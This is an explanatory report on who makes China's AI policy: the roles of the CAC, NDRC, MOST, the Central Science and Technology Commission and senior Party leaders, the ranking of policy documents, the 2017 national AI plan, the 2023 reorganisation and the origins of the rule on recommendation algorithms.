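# Who controls China's AI policy, and what outside observers can infer about its leaders' views on safety

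## How the Chinese party and state are arranged to decide on AI

Two overlapping organisations make China's policy on artificial intelligence (AI): the Chinese Communist Party, which has ruled the country since 1949, and the state it directs. The state consists of a cabinet, its ministries and regulators, and a legislature. China has no ministry for AI. The internet regulator writes most of the binding rules, the economic planning agency coordinates the ministries, and a handful of Party leaders above them set the direction, usually in private.

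Foreign governments now have a practical reason to understand this arrangement. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi Jinping and US President Donald Trump agreed to open government talks on AI. Such talks will achieve little if the Chinese officials taking part cannot commit the relevant agencies to what is agreed. It also matters whether China's leaders fear losing control of AI systems or are mainly worried about what citizens might read on them.

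Most of the record is not public. Official documents and announcements give the outline, and journalists and analysts with private contacts add details that the authorities never confirm. Outsiders guess the rest from who signs rules and who attends and speaks at meetings.

### From the General Secretary to the ministries

Formally, the Party's leadership is elected from the bottom up. A congress meets every five years and elects a Central Committee of several hundred people. The Central Committee then elects the Politburo, which has about two dozen members, and the Politburo Standing Committee, made up of the seven most senior. The Politburo exercises the Central Committee's powers when the committee is not meeting, according to Outlook India's *China’s Politburo Explained*. Xi has headed the Party as General Secretary since 2012.

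In practice, proposals move from the top down. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the official account of that October's meeting, reports that the Politburo presided, Xi explained a draft resolution on Party discipline, and the Central Committee adopted it.

The Politburo has shrunk since 2022. The Party has purged three of the 24 members it chose that year (He Weidong, Zhang Youxia and Ma Xingrui), and on 24 November 2026 state media announced an investigation of a fourth, the Shanghai party chief Chen Jining, according to The Korea Times' *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, Xinhua says* (2026). One general joined in October, so the Politburo officially has 22 members, including Chen. The Irish Times' *Xi's corruption purge takes down a rising political star in China* (2026) calls the purge the biggest clean-out of the leadership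 since 1976.

The seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee cannot follow the daily business of a dozen agencies, so the Party works through commissions. Each commission is headed by a top leader and sets direction for several ministries, and one agency usually serves as its office. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission covers the internet, including censorship. The Central Science and Technology Commission (CSTC), which the Party set up in 2023, covers research, and the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission covers the economy. Other commissions deal with AI as it relates to national security, foreign affairs or the transfer of civilian technology to the military.

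The State Council, China's cabinet, comes next. Led by Premier Li Qiang, it issues national plans and oversees the ministries. Its agenda is broad. CGTN's *State Council executive meeting addresses workplace safety, computing networks and more* (2026) describes a single session, which Li chaired on 11 September.

The most useful outside guide to how these layers share the work on AI is Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the May 2026 summit. Sheehan says it is partly informed speculation. According to the guide, ministries and regulators issue almost all AI regulations. The leaders and commissions above them matter for direction and approval but seldom work on detailed requirements. The State Council issues the big development plans. Sheehan adds that the Party holds real power even in organisations that formally belong to the state, through either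 a direct reporting line or a Party committee inside the ministry. A minister therefore answers to both the Premier and the Party.

A typical AI rule would start with a leader or a Party document naming a problem. An agency then drafts a text and seeks agreement from other agencies whose responsibilities it affects. A senior official approves the text, the agency publishes it, and local offices and companies have to comply. Outsiders can usually see the published text and the signatures on it, but they almost never see the approval.

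### One office, two identities

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the clearest case of a body that belongs to both Party and state. Xi created a Party group for internet affairs in February 2014 and raised it to a commission in March 2018. The commission's members are leaders with other jobs, so the CAC serves as its permanent staff, preparing its business and following up its decisions. The CAC is also a government regulator with legal power to write rules and punish companies. Asia Society's *Technology* (2023), a profile of the bodies that govern technology in China, attributes the CAC's unusual prominence among commission offices to this double position under the Central Committee and the State Council.

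As a Party office, the CAC can take a problem to the commission's chair and bring back an instruction, which it can then use its powers as a state regulator to turn into a rule that binds companies. It showed the strength of those powers in 2021, when it investigated the ride-hailing company DiDi over its share listing in New York. The CAC declared after the fact that the listing had needed a cybersecurity review and blocked the app during the review, and DiDi eventually delisted from New York.

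Appointments also show the CAC's party and state sides. Zhuang Rongwen has led the CAC since 2018. He also directs the commission's office and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from mid-2026. But the cabinet announced the appointment of a new CAC deputy director in September 2026, as Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) records. Zhuang is the main author of China's AI rules, and his second job in propaganda helps to explain why the early rules focus so much on online content.

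The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) has had a similar arrangement since 2023, as the office of the CSTC.

### What each agency does on AI

The CAC has regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. It also runs the registration system that companies must go through before offering a generative AI service to the public.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the State Council's economic planning agency and, despite its name, not a Party commission. It plans computing infrastructure and leads the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership also asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though this assignment has not been made public. He had heard, but could not confirm, that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group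 for this purpose. The Asia Society briefing mentions a reported semiconductor leading group with its office at the NDRC, and places an AI unit within it under a vice-chair, Huang Ru. The two accounts are loosely consistent, but neither is official. Firmer evidence of the NDRC's role in AI policy is that it has been the second signatory on key AI regulations since mid-2023.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) advises the leadership on the long-term direction of science and funds major national research projects. It now influences domestic AI regulation mostly indirectly. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles AI in manufacturing and other industries, and co-signs the rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). MIIT's subordinate institutes, which test products and write standards, do much of the technical work behind those rules.

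The foreign ministry represents China in AI diplomacy. The head of its arms control department has the title of coordinator for AI affairs, but according to the Asia Society briefing, the ministry lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the domestic agencies responsible for AI.

Two ministries handle security. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, enforces network-security requirements on companies, pursues cybercrime and co-signs AI rules. The Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, publicly called for quickly creating a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

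The National People's Congress, China's legislature, passes statutes. Its committee on education, science, culture and public health supervises legislative work on science and technology. Three of the Congress's statutes apply to AI companies, though none is specifically about AI. They cover cybersecurity, passed in 2016, and data security and personal information protection, both passed in 2021.

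### The military's separate channel

The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not to the State Council, so military work on AI bypasses the CAC, the NDRC and the Premier. Since 2018, the commission's own science and technology arm has run "rapid response groups" in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. According to the Asia Society briefing, these groups watch for breakthroughs in commercial technology and connect them to military users, which gives the military a way to track advanced AI and send its own assessments upward.

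Several bodies link the military and civilian sides. A Party commission for military-civil fusion, directed by Xi, has existed since 2017, and the CSTC is mandated to coordinate this fusion in science and technology. MIIT manages the agency that oversees the defence industries.

The Central Military Commission, at the top of the military channel, had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin (ABC Color, *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi*, 2026). The October 2026 meeting promoted Zhang to the Politburo, which until then had no serving officer left (Wu, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, 2026), but did not announce anyone for the commission's vacant seats. Zhang made his career largely in military discipline and internal investigations. Whoever advises Xi on the military uses of AI is probably a lower-ranking person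 whose name is not public, though this is a guess based on the list of members.

### The leaders above these bodies

Six people hold the posts that matter most for AI as of December 2026.

| Leader | Main posts | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | General Secretary; chairman of the Central Military Commission | Final authority; chairs the financial and economic commission |
| Li Qiang | Premier; Standing Committee | Heads the State Council; vice-chair of the financial and economic commission |
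| Cai Qi | Fifth-ranked member of the Standing Committee; Xi's chief of staff | Reported chair of the cyberspace commission, above the CAC |
| Ding Xuexiang | Sixth-ranked member of the Standing Committee; Executive Vice Premier | Chair of the CSTC, by Sheehan's account; the NDRC is in his portfolio |
| He Lifeng | Vice Premier; Politburo | Runs the financial and economic commission's office; former head of the NDRC; leads trade talks with Washington |
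| Zhang Guoqing | Vice Premier; Politburo | Oversees MIIT and state-owned companies |

Some of these entries rest on better evidence than others. The October communique names Xi as General Secretary. Li opened an internet conference as Premier on 3 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026). Ma's *Xi Jinping’s ‘chief of staff’ Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm* (2026) reports that Cai took over the Party's academy for senior officials in June. He was still on the Standing Committee in November, when he met Vladimir Putin at Shenzhen airport, according to AiF's *Путина в аэропорту встретил член ПК Политбюро ЦК Компартии КНР*. The latest full account of Ding's, He's and Zhang's portfolios is the Asia Society's, from mid-2026. None of the three is among the four Politburo members whom The Korea Times listed in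 November as purged or under investigation.

Cai's cyberspace post is less certain, because the Party has never announced it. South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say* cites three unnamed official sources, one of whom dated the change to the first half of 2023. According to the newspaper, the Party seldom announces who chairs a commission, but the official statement after a meeting normally gives the members' titles. The cyberspace and science commissions were the only ones at that point whose statements did not. Xinhua's report of a cybersecurity meeting in July 2023 described Cai as the most senior official present and said he read out a directive from Xi, but it did not mention a new chair.

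Later publications repeat the claim. Sheehan states it as fact, and a later edition of the Asia Society profile says "reportedly". They do not seem to add independent evidence, so it is safer to treat the claim as resting on one well-sourced report. It is still probably right, since it matches Cai's visible role. The newspaper's sources also say that Cai answers to Xi and keeps him informed, so the change may have transferred administrative work more than authority.

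Even informed outsiders can be months behind on such changes. In December 2023, months after the reported handover, the Asia Society profile still listed Xi as the cyberspace commission's director. It also suggested that Xi might head the new CSTC, a post that Sheehan now says Ding holds.

### Which documents outrank which

Chinese AI policy appears in several kinds of document, though English-language reports often call them all "rules". They are listed below in order of political weight. Most of the examples appear in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), which lists the main AI governance documents and the bodies that issued them.

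| Document | Who issues it | AI example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee, sometimes jointly with the State Council | 2020 outline on a "rule-of-law-based society" | Tells every Party and state body what to work towards |
| Plan or opinion | State Council | 2017 national AI plan | Gives tasks to ministries and provinces |
| Law | National People's Congress or its standing committee | 2021 Data Security Law | Binds everyone |
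| Departmental rule | CAC or a ministry, usually with co-signers | 2021 provisions on recommendation algorithms | Binds the companies it covers |
| Technical standard | Standards committees such as TC260 | Test procedures for generative AI | Spells out how a company can comply |

The list would be in a different order if it were ranked by legal force. In Chinese law, statutes outrank anything the State Council issues, State Council regulations outrank departmental rules, and Party decisions are not part of the ranking. Plans and opinions contain no penalties for companies that ignore them. But officials must obey the Party, the Party decides what the legislature takes up, and ministries must report on the tasks that State Council plans assign them. Political weight therefore predicts what the agencies will do next, even though legal force determines what a company can be punished for today.

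Standards rank lowest in the hierarchy of rules, but they may affect companies most. The CAC requires tests before a company releases a model, and it guides the work of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. A standard that sets the test questions and the pass mark can matter more to an engineer than the rule it implements.

Influence runs both up and down the list. An example of downward influence is the Central Committee's outline of December 2020, the first Party document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC published a draft on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and four agencies issued the final text on the last day of that year. Influence also ran upward. MOST released a draft on ethics in science and technology in July 2021, and the Central Committee and the State Council issued a joint opinion based on it in March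 2022. The name at the head of a document is therefore poor evidence of who wrote it.

### The two meanings of anquan

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety", meaning protection from accidents such as a machine malfunction, and "security", meaning protection from threats such as spies or saboteurs. Chinese speakers can add words to distinguish the two. In official use, anquan also includes the security of Party rule.

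The Chinese word anquan can mean either "security" or "safety", and a translator's choice between them affects how readers understand the policy. Companies that register an algorithm must file an assessment of its anquan. Sheehan translates the title as an "algorithm security self-assessment report" and adds that "safety" would also be correct. To a reader in San Francisco, "security" suggests protection against hackers, while "safety" suggests testing for dangerous behaviour. The rules behind the form were mainly about the spread of information. According to a later account by Sheehan, the CAC spent most of the past five years concentrating on what it calls "content security", meaning the political risk in what a system shows or writes. Over roughly the last two years, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have kept using the word anquan while widening their attention to psychological harm,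 AI-enabled cyber attacks and AI agents. One of their published frameworks also deals with loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts in ways people can no longer direct or stop.

Counting how often a leader says "AI safety" in translation is therefore nearly useless. Observers can learn more from the harm that the speaker names alongside the word. A passage on anquan that goes on to discuss public opinion and social stability is about political control, while one that goes on to discuss systems escaping human direction is about a risk that a Western safety researcher would recognise. When the text names no harm, as in the October communique's phrase about "ensuring both development and security", observers can infer almost nothing from it about whether leaders are worried about AI accidents.

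### Bargain or command

Scholars have two broad accounts of how such a structure produces decisions. The older, "fragmented authoritarianism", goes back to *Policy Making in China* (1988) by the American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, which drew largely on decisions about energy. It explains policy through bureaucratic rank. A Chinese ministry cannot give orders to another ministry or to a province, because they stand at the same level. A policy that needs several of them therefore needs their consent, and each can delay it, weaken it or ask for something in return. Only a more senior leader can settle a dispute, and such leaders are short of time, so policy becomes whatever the agencies can agree on.

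AI fits this account because it falls under many agencies' mandates. The police and the CAC both have claims on network security. The CAC used to lead on data policy but in 2023 lost part of that field to a new data agency under the NDRC. Several agencies sign the rules. The Asia Society briefing describes the system as "fragmented by design", with agencies that pursue overlapping agendas and check one another. It finds that no single body has both the skill to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the result. In a January 2026 speech that a Party journal published in October, Xi himself complained that some directives are not applied or are applied wrongly, ABC Color reports.

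The rival account is that Xi has broken this pattern by centralising, so that Party commissions decide and agencies execute. Its best argument is that a commission's chair outranks every minister, and one of the agencies concerned works as the commission's own staff, so there is now a permanent body that can settle disputes. On the Asia Society's reading, the creation of the CSTC significantly weakened the State Council in science policy relative to the Party bodies under Xi. Resistance has also become dangerous. The October 2026 meeting confirmed the expulsion of 33 civilian and military officials, including Jin Zhuanglong, a former head of MIIT. No evidence ties his fall to AI policy, but it could still deter his successors from defying the centre on any subject. The same meeting called for the "centralized, unified leadership" of the Central Committee, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum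 concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026).

Overlap among agencies is consistent with both accounts, although people often cite it as if it settled the question. The Asia Society itself says that Xi has balanced senior leaders' portfolios so that nobody below him holds the whole AI agenda. If that is right, the fragmentation is one of the ways he keeps control. To tell the accounts apart, observers would need a case in which the agencies changed an outcome that the leadership wanted, rather than filled in details that it did not care about.

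If agencies bargain over AI policy, the signs should include drafts that soften after consultation, a growing list of signatories or laws that stall for years. If they are following a leader's orders, they should act soon after his instructions, use the same phrases in every document and publish no drafts. These signs can mislead, because a law may stall when the leader changes his mind, and a quick, uniform response may consist of slogans and little action. Both accounts may also be right about different kinds of decision, with agencies bargaining over technical rules and top leaders dictating anything that involves the United States.

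Five questions, put to one decision at a time, bring the difference into the open:

1. Who put the matter on the agenda? A leader's speech or a Party document that comes before any agency's work favours the centralising account. An agency or a group of scholars that pressed the issue for years beforehand favours the other.
2. Who drafted the decision? Signatures and the order in which they appear are the usual evidence, and private accounts sometimes correct them.
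3. Who approved it? This is generally the weakest part of the record, and an answer often has to remain a probability.
4. Who carried it out, and did they do what the text required? Xi's complaint is a warning against assuming that they did.
5. What could an outsider have inferred at the time? Only material that was public or in private circulation at that date counts. Almost any decision looks predictable once the outcome is known.

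## The 2017 national AI plan and the 2023 reorganisation

On 20 July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, China's first systematic national plan for AI. MOST, the science ministry, led the work on the plan and housed the office that carried it out. It gradually lost that lead to the CAC and the NDRC, although the largest formal change, a reorganisation of Party and state bodies in March 2023, moved it closer to the top leaders.

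### Who made the plan

Li Meng, then a vice-minister at MOST, gave the fullest official account of the plan's origins at a State Council Information Office (2017) briefing the day after publication. Li said that in July 2016 Xu Kuangdi and other academicians (members of China's national academies of science and engineering) proposed a major national research programme on AI. The central leadership quickly accepted the idea and decided to draw up a development plan as well. Li also credited Xi, who had issued several written instructions telling officials to get ahead in the field.

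Li gave no dates for Xi's instructions, so his account does not settle whether Xi or the scientists acted first. Judging by the dated record, some officials were working on AI before either of them. The government's three-year AI plan under its "Internet+" campaign dates from May 2016 and is available in English as CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an early analysis of how officials carried out the 2017 plan, lists the NDRC as the issuer of the 2016 plan.

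Many people see the 2017 plan as China's answer to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* cites two unnamed professors who had advised the government and who told the New York Times that the defeats played a role. If a match helped to prompt the decision, it was more likely the South Korean player Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 than the Chinese champion Ke Jie's in May 2017, which came ten months after the academicians made their proposal.

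Li named MOST, the NDRC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering as the drafting bodies. They worked with other agencies under the direct leadership of Vice Premier Liu Yandong. The academy had organised the preparatory studies, and several hundred experts from the academies, universities and companies took part.

Several signs point to MOST as the lead drafter. Li put it first in his list. South China Morning Post's *Beijing to set out artificial intelligence development plan up to 2030* reported that its minister, Wan Gang, announced before publication that the draft was ready. Three MOST officials answered the questions at the briefing, without anyone from the NDRC or the academy. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) concluded in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* that a "waning" MOST and the related science bureaucracy had clearly driven the plan, because the text linked AI to almost every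 other notable science programme. Sheehan more cautiously calls MOST "likely the lead author". His caution seems right, since the academy's preparatory work may have shaped the content before the ministries began writing.

Unusually, Li also disclosed that both the Politburo Standing Committee and an executive meeting of the State Council had approved the plan. He did not give the dates or mention any changes they made.

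The plan's text has traces of bargaining. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden, compared it to a child's Christmas list, with many wishes and little about how to fulfil them. He thought the drafters had included several passages only to placate agencies whose consent they needed. But he warned against dismissing the plan as paperwork, because drafting it had required political capital and considerable money would follow.

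### Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The plan set goals for technology, industry and regulation at three dates, which the table takes from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and rules in some areas |
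| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | World-leading; China the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and ethical norms |

The 2017 plan calls for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and directs officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It also proposes international work on "robot alienation" and safety supervision, but does not explain the risks behind the proposal.

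Li's answers to journalists give a better idea of what officials thought. He said the effects of AI on the economy and society were controllable overall. He also reported a widespread international view that "strong" AI, close to human intelligence, would arrive around 2050, and distinguished it from the "new generation" of data-driven systems that the plan covered. An outsider could have inferred in 2017 that officials had heard of the long-term dangers and saw them as decades away.

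Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, sees more ambition in the plan, arguing that it made generalisable intelligence a core research target from the start. He quotes a line about "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The line shows that the drafters wanted research on more general methods, but given Li's explanation, it is weak evidence that they were planning for a system with human-level abilities.

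### Offices, experts and money

The plan assigned coordination to a leading group on science and technology reform, made up of senior officials from several agencies, and daily business to an office inside MOST. Murphy writes in *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* that fifteen ministries and commissions sent representatives to this office, and dates its founding to a kick-off meeting on 15 November 2017. New America dates the founding to September and adds that three military organisations had seats.

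At the November meeting, MOST announced a 27-member expert committee to advise on major AI projects. Seventeen members were academicians, including the committee's head, Pan Yunhe. Five came from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and the chip designer Horizon Robotics. Murphy found Chinese media reports of only one later event that the full committee attended, a work conference in February 2019.

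The committee seldom met in full, so it probably mattered more through its individual members. One member, Gao Wen of Peking University, later lectured the Politburo. Another, the chip researcher Huang Ru, is probably the Huang Ru who is now a vice-chair of the NDRC. MOST's expert committees also published principles on AI ethics and governance, and Sheehan finds their influence in later documents such as China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

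The plan's main research project used both public and private money. The Ministry of Science and Technology's call for proposals for 2020, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, offered about 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks. Applicants working on key shared technologies or practical applications had to find at least two yuan elsewhere for every yuan from the state. For chips and sensors the ratio was one to one, so the ministry was steering at least as much outside money as its own.

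Local governments responded quickly. Shanghai issued its own plan in November 2017 and signed an agreement with 15 AI organisations the next month. A development zone in Wuhan set aside 200 million yuan a year for recruitment and innovation. Beijing announced an AI industrial park, though New America saw no major resources committed to it.

The plan often gave official recognition to work that companies were already doing. MOST named four companies to a "National Team" and assigned each a field it was already working in: smart cities for Alibaba, self-driving vehicles for Baidu, medical imaging for Tencent and voice recognition for iFlytek. New America concluded that the government was taking advantage of a surge in private development.

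Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, give the plan more credit for mobilising resources. They report that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, but the plan appeared only in the second half of 2017, so it cannot explain the whole rise. Their stronger argument is that the plan redirected the state's existing venture capital funds towards AI. These funds were spread more widely across the country than private ones and could invest in inland regions that private capital did not reach.

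Even in these early years, MOST shared AI policy with other agencies. In autumn 2017 the NDRC announced an AI industry alliance of more than 200 companies, and in December MIIT published a three-year plan for the industry. New America considered the NDRC "equally influential" at the time, because it could hand out grants quickly and had a say in foreign investment. MOST controlled most of the central government's research funding but was a small ministry with few companies or industry bodies under it.

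### The study session of October 2018

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, 15 months after the State Council published the plan. Gao Wen lectured, the members discussed AI and Xi spoke, according to the readout in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Xi called for stronger basic research and for core technologies that China itself controls. He also told officials to analyse and prevent potential risks and to keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable", which the plan had already asked for in nearly the same words.

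Johnson writes that this session "operationalized" the plan, which is hard to reconcile with the dates. The implementation office, the expert committee, the National Team and several local plans all existed by the end of 2017, and the Politburo Standing Committee had approved the policy before any of them existed. The session may only have pushed lower officials to take an existing policy seriously. The scholar Yiyi Lu, whom DigiChina quotes, says the uses of such meetings include sending signals to lower officials, helping to implement policy, building consensus among the leaders and polishing their image.

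The wording also suggests that Xi supplied a general direction, the experts and ministries worked out the content, and Xi then repeated it with his authority behind it. The plan's opening sentence, that AI will profoundly change human society and the world, closely matches what Li said Xi had written in his instructions. In 2018, Xi's description of AI's new characteristics, such as deep learning and human-machine cooperation, in turn followed a list in the plan almost item by item.

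Gao Wen's role fits this pattern. He sat on the committee that advised on carrying out the plan, so the Politburo was hearing from someone already involved in the policy. The readout does not include his lecture, so outsiders cannot tell whether he raised risks that Xi left out of his speech. The study session came more than a year after the plan, so an observer who waited for it before taking Chinese AI policy seriously would have been late.

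### What changed in March 2023

By 2023 MOST had lost influence over AI policy to the CAC. Singer and Sheehan describe the science ministry as "clearly secondary" from 2020 onwards. By then hundreds of millions of people were getting their news, entertainment and shopping through recommendation algorithms, and the leadership worried about losing control over what people saw. MOST's research funding was of little use against that problem, while the CAC already policed online content.

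The 2023 reorganisation covered much more than AI. The Party's Central Committee adopted the scheme in February, and the legislature approved the State Council's part of it in March. Outsiders do not know who proposed the changes to science policy. The CSTC received a wide mandate, including settling major strategic questions, choosing national research missions and coordinating the national laboratories.

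The CSTC also absorbed four older leading groups, according to Asia Society. One of them, the group on science and technology reform, had been responsible for coordinating the 2017 AI plan. The CSTC took charge of two expert bodies as well, a secretive committee that has advised the top leaders on science since 2019 and a national committee on research ethics.

MOST became the CSTC's office and gave up many of its operational duties. MIIT took over high-tech industry, science parks and technology markets. The NDRC took over planning for how science should serve economic growth, and the human resources ministry became responsible for recruiting foreign experts. MOST also gave up rural science and science for social development. It kept national strategy, basic research and major projects, and it still supervised a foundation that distributes more than US$5 billion a year in research grants.

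People in China have told Sheehan that MOST is now supposed to be "the OSTP of China", a reference to the White House science office. He is unsure how close the parallel is, because MOST still hands out research money itself. MOST's role in regulation has shrunk further since the reorganisation. It had led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews of sensitive research, including AI, but MIIT took the lead when the government finalised the regulation in 2025.

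### Did power move to the Party?

The CSTC's mandate is public, but outsiders can see very little of how the commission uses it. At the end of 2023, the authorities had not published the names of its leaders or members. Sheehan's 2026 guide names only the chair, Ding Xuexiang, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, who heads the office. It describes no meeting or decision on AI.

Asia Society plausibly judges that the CSTC weakened the State Council. This Party commission now chooses the main research missions, and a science minister who disagrees with the Premier can turn to its chair, who also sits on the Politburo Standing Committee.

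For AI, the change seems smaller, because the Party already had the final say. In 2017 the Politburo Standing Committee approved the plan, and according to Creemers and colleagues, Xi exercised influence through the leading group that coordinated the work. In 2023 the Party merged that group with others to form the higher-status CSTC and kept MOST as the ministry doing the staff work. The CSTC's chair is also the Executive Vice Premier, so the State Council is still represented. "Consolidation" therefore describes the change better than "takeover", although a record of the CSTC overruling the State Council would be a good reason to revise this view.

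Like the CAC, MOST now serves as the office of a Party commission, but only the CAC became a powerful AI regulator. The CAC had legal powers over companies and was responsible for a problem that worried the leaders. MOST gained access to the leadership but lost much of its direct contact with industry, and that access alone did not restore its leading role in AI policy.

### The NDRC's unannounced role

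The same reorganisation strengthened the NDRC by giving it a new agency, the National Data Administration, to build up a market for data and plan the digital economy. Some of the agency's duties came from the NDRC itself. Others came from the CAC, including smart cities, digital public services and data sharing between government departments. The CAC had treated data mainly as something to secure, whereas the new agency's job was to get businesses and officials to use it. The agency's first director had a background at the CAC, and Sheehan thinks the appointment may have been a political compromise.

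The NDRC reportedly took on its unannounced role as coordinator of AI policy in the same period. According to Sheehan, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 revealed an alarming gap with the United States just as China's leaders were reconsidering their crackdown on technology companies. The NDRC would have been a sensible choice because China's economy was weak and the NDRC had money, experience with computing infrastructure and an interest in growth.

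The main public evidence of the NDRC's influence is still its second place among the signatories of AI rules, beginning with the generative AI rules of July 2023. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a partial measure of influence. But joint documents commonly list ministries in a fixed order of protocol, with the NDRC near the top, so its presence on the list is better evidence than its position. The NDRC, an economic planning agency, had joined in regulating chatbots, and the final rules were softer than the CAC's first draft.

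Singer and Sheehan also describe a possible mechanism. The government was trying to set up reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy, especially business confidence, and these could give the NDRC a reason to comment on other agencies' drafts. The NDRC's public assignment in 2025 to lead the AI Plus programme makes the earlier story more credible, but proves only that the NDRC coordinates that programme.

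However, some evidence suggests that the NDRC did not have clear authority over the whole field. China sent a MOST vice-minister, the former AI scientist Wu Zhaohui, to the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023. When Chinese and American officials held talks on AI in May 2024, the Chinese readout listed MOST before the NDRC. Diplomatic line-ups may reveal little about power at home, but an agency with such authority would probably have been more prominent.

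The private accounts are also weaker confirmation than they seem. Sheehan co-wrote the 2025 paper and wrote the 2026 guide alone, so the two may rest on the same conversations. Neither gives the date of the instruction or identifies the leader who gave it, and it is unclear whether a written order exists. They also do not explain how the NDRC would settle a dispute with the CAC, which answers to a different member of the Standing Committee, or how the NDRC's work relates to the CSTC's. The NDRC probably gained some kind of coordinating role in 2023, but it is unknown whether it can make another agency change course.

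The July 2023 signature list was a better guide to AI policy than the March organisation chart, from which an outsider could reasonably have expected MOST to gain influence. In December, when the list was already public, Asia Society still expected MOST to become more influential in science and technology policy, though perhaps not in regulation.

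## Rules on algorithms and chatbots, and the general AI law that was put off

Between December 2021 and July 2023, the CAC and other agencies issued three binding rules on AI, covering recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots. In June 2023, the State Council announced it would begin preparing a general AI law to submit to the legislature. Legal scholars helped shape the rules and campaigned for the law, but as of late 2026 China still has no general AI law.

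### The policy funnel

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, follows the first two rules through what he calls a "policy funnel". It has four layers:

1. **Real-world roots.** A new technology, business model or scandal creates a problem. Economic and social conditions also limit what regulators can afford to do about it.
2. **Xi Jinping and Party ideology.** The leadership's general outlook determines whether officials see the event as a problem at all, and which solutions nobody will propose.
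3. **The "world of ideas".** Scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over what to do. They have little room on a subject such as Taiwan but a good deal on AI, which is technical and new.
4. **The Party and state bureaucracies.** An agency writes the text, negotiates with other agencies and publishes it.

Proposals can move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan finds that most of the activity on AI has been in the last two. Xi personally intervened in the crackdown on private tutoring and in the cancelled share listing of the finance company Ant Group, but state media have not described him as directing the AI rules. The rules also lack the uncompromising character of policies he has taken over. The inference that he did not direct them relies on the absence of such reports, but it is reasonable because many of the clauses can be traced to particular scholars, journalists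 or companies.

Sheehan built the funnel by working backwards from finished regulations, so it explains how proposals succeed better than why others stall. That makes the general AI law, which was put off, a useful test of the funnel.

### Toutiao and the first rule

The rule on recommendation algorithms grew out of a dispute about who chooses the news. By 2016 Toutiao, an app made by ByteDance, was the most popular news app in China. Its algorithm chose stories for each user based on their interests. In a magazine interview that December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, rejected the idea that Toutiao needed an editor-in-chief or should teach its users values. The Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, replied with an editorial arguing that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. Before algorithms chose stories, the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible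 for featuring one.

The government punished companies that used recommendation algorithms well before it regulated the algorithms. The People's Daily website published attacks on recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days in September 2017. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, which people used to share jokes.

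The CAC knew how to control content but had less expertise in AI. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance, led in practice by a think tank under MIIT, to set up a committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The committee held workshops with companies and academics, wrote a voluntary pledge and drafted technical requirements. By 2020 the alliance had turned the requirements into a certificate for news apps. The CAC also put some early requirements into a broad rule on online content in December 2019. A year later the Party's Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, taking up work the CAC had started. Sheehan treats this as a success for the CAC's lobbying.

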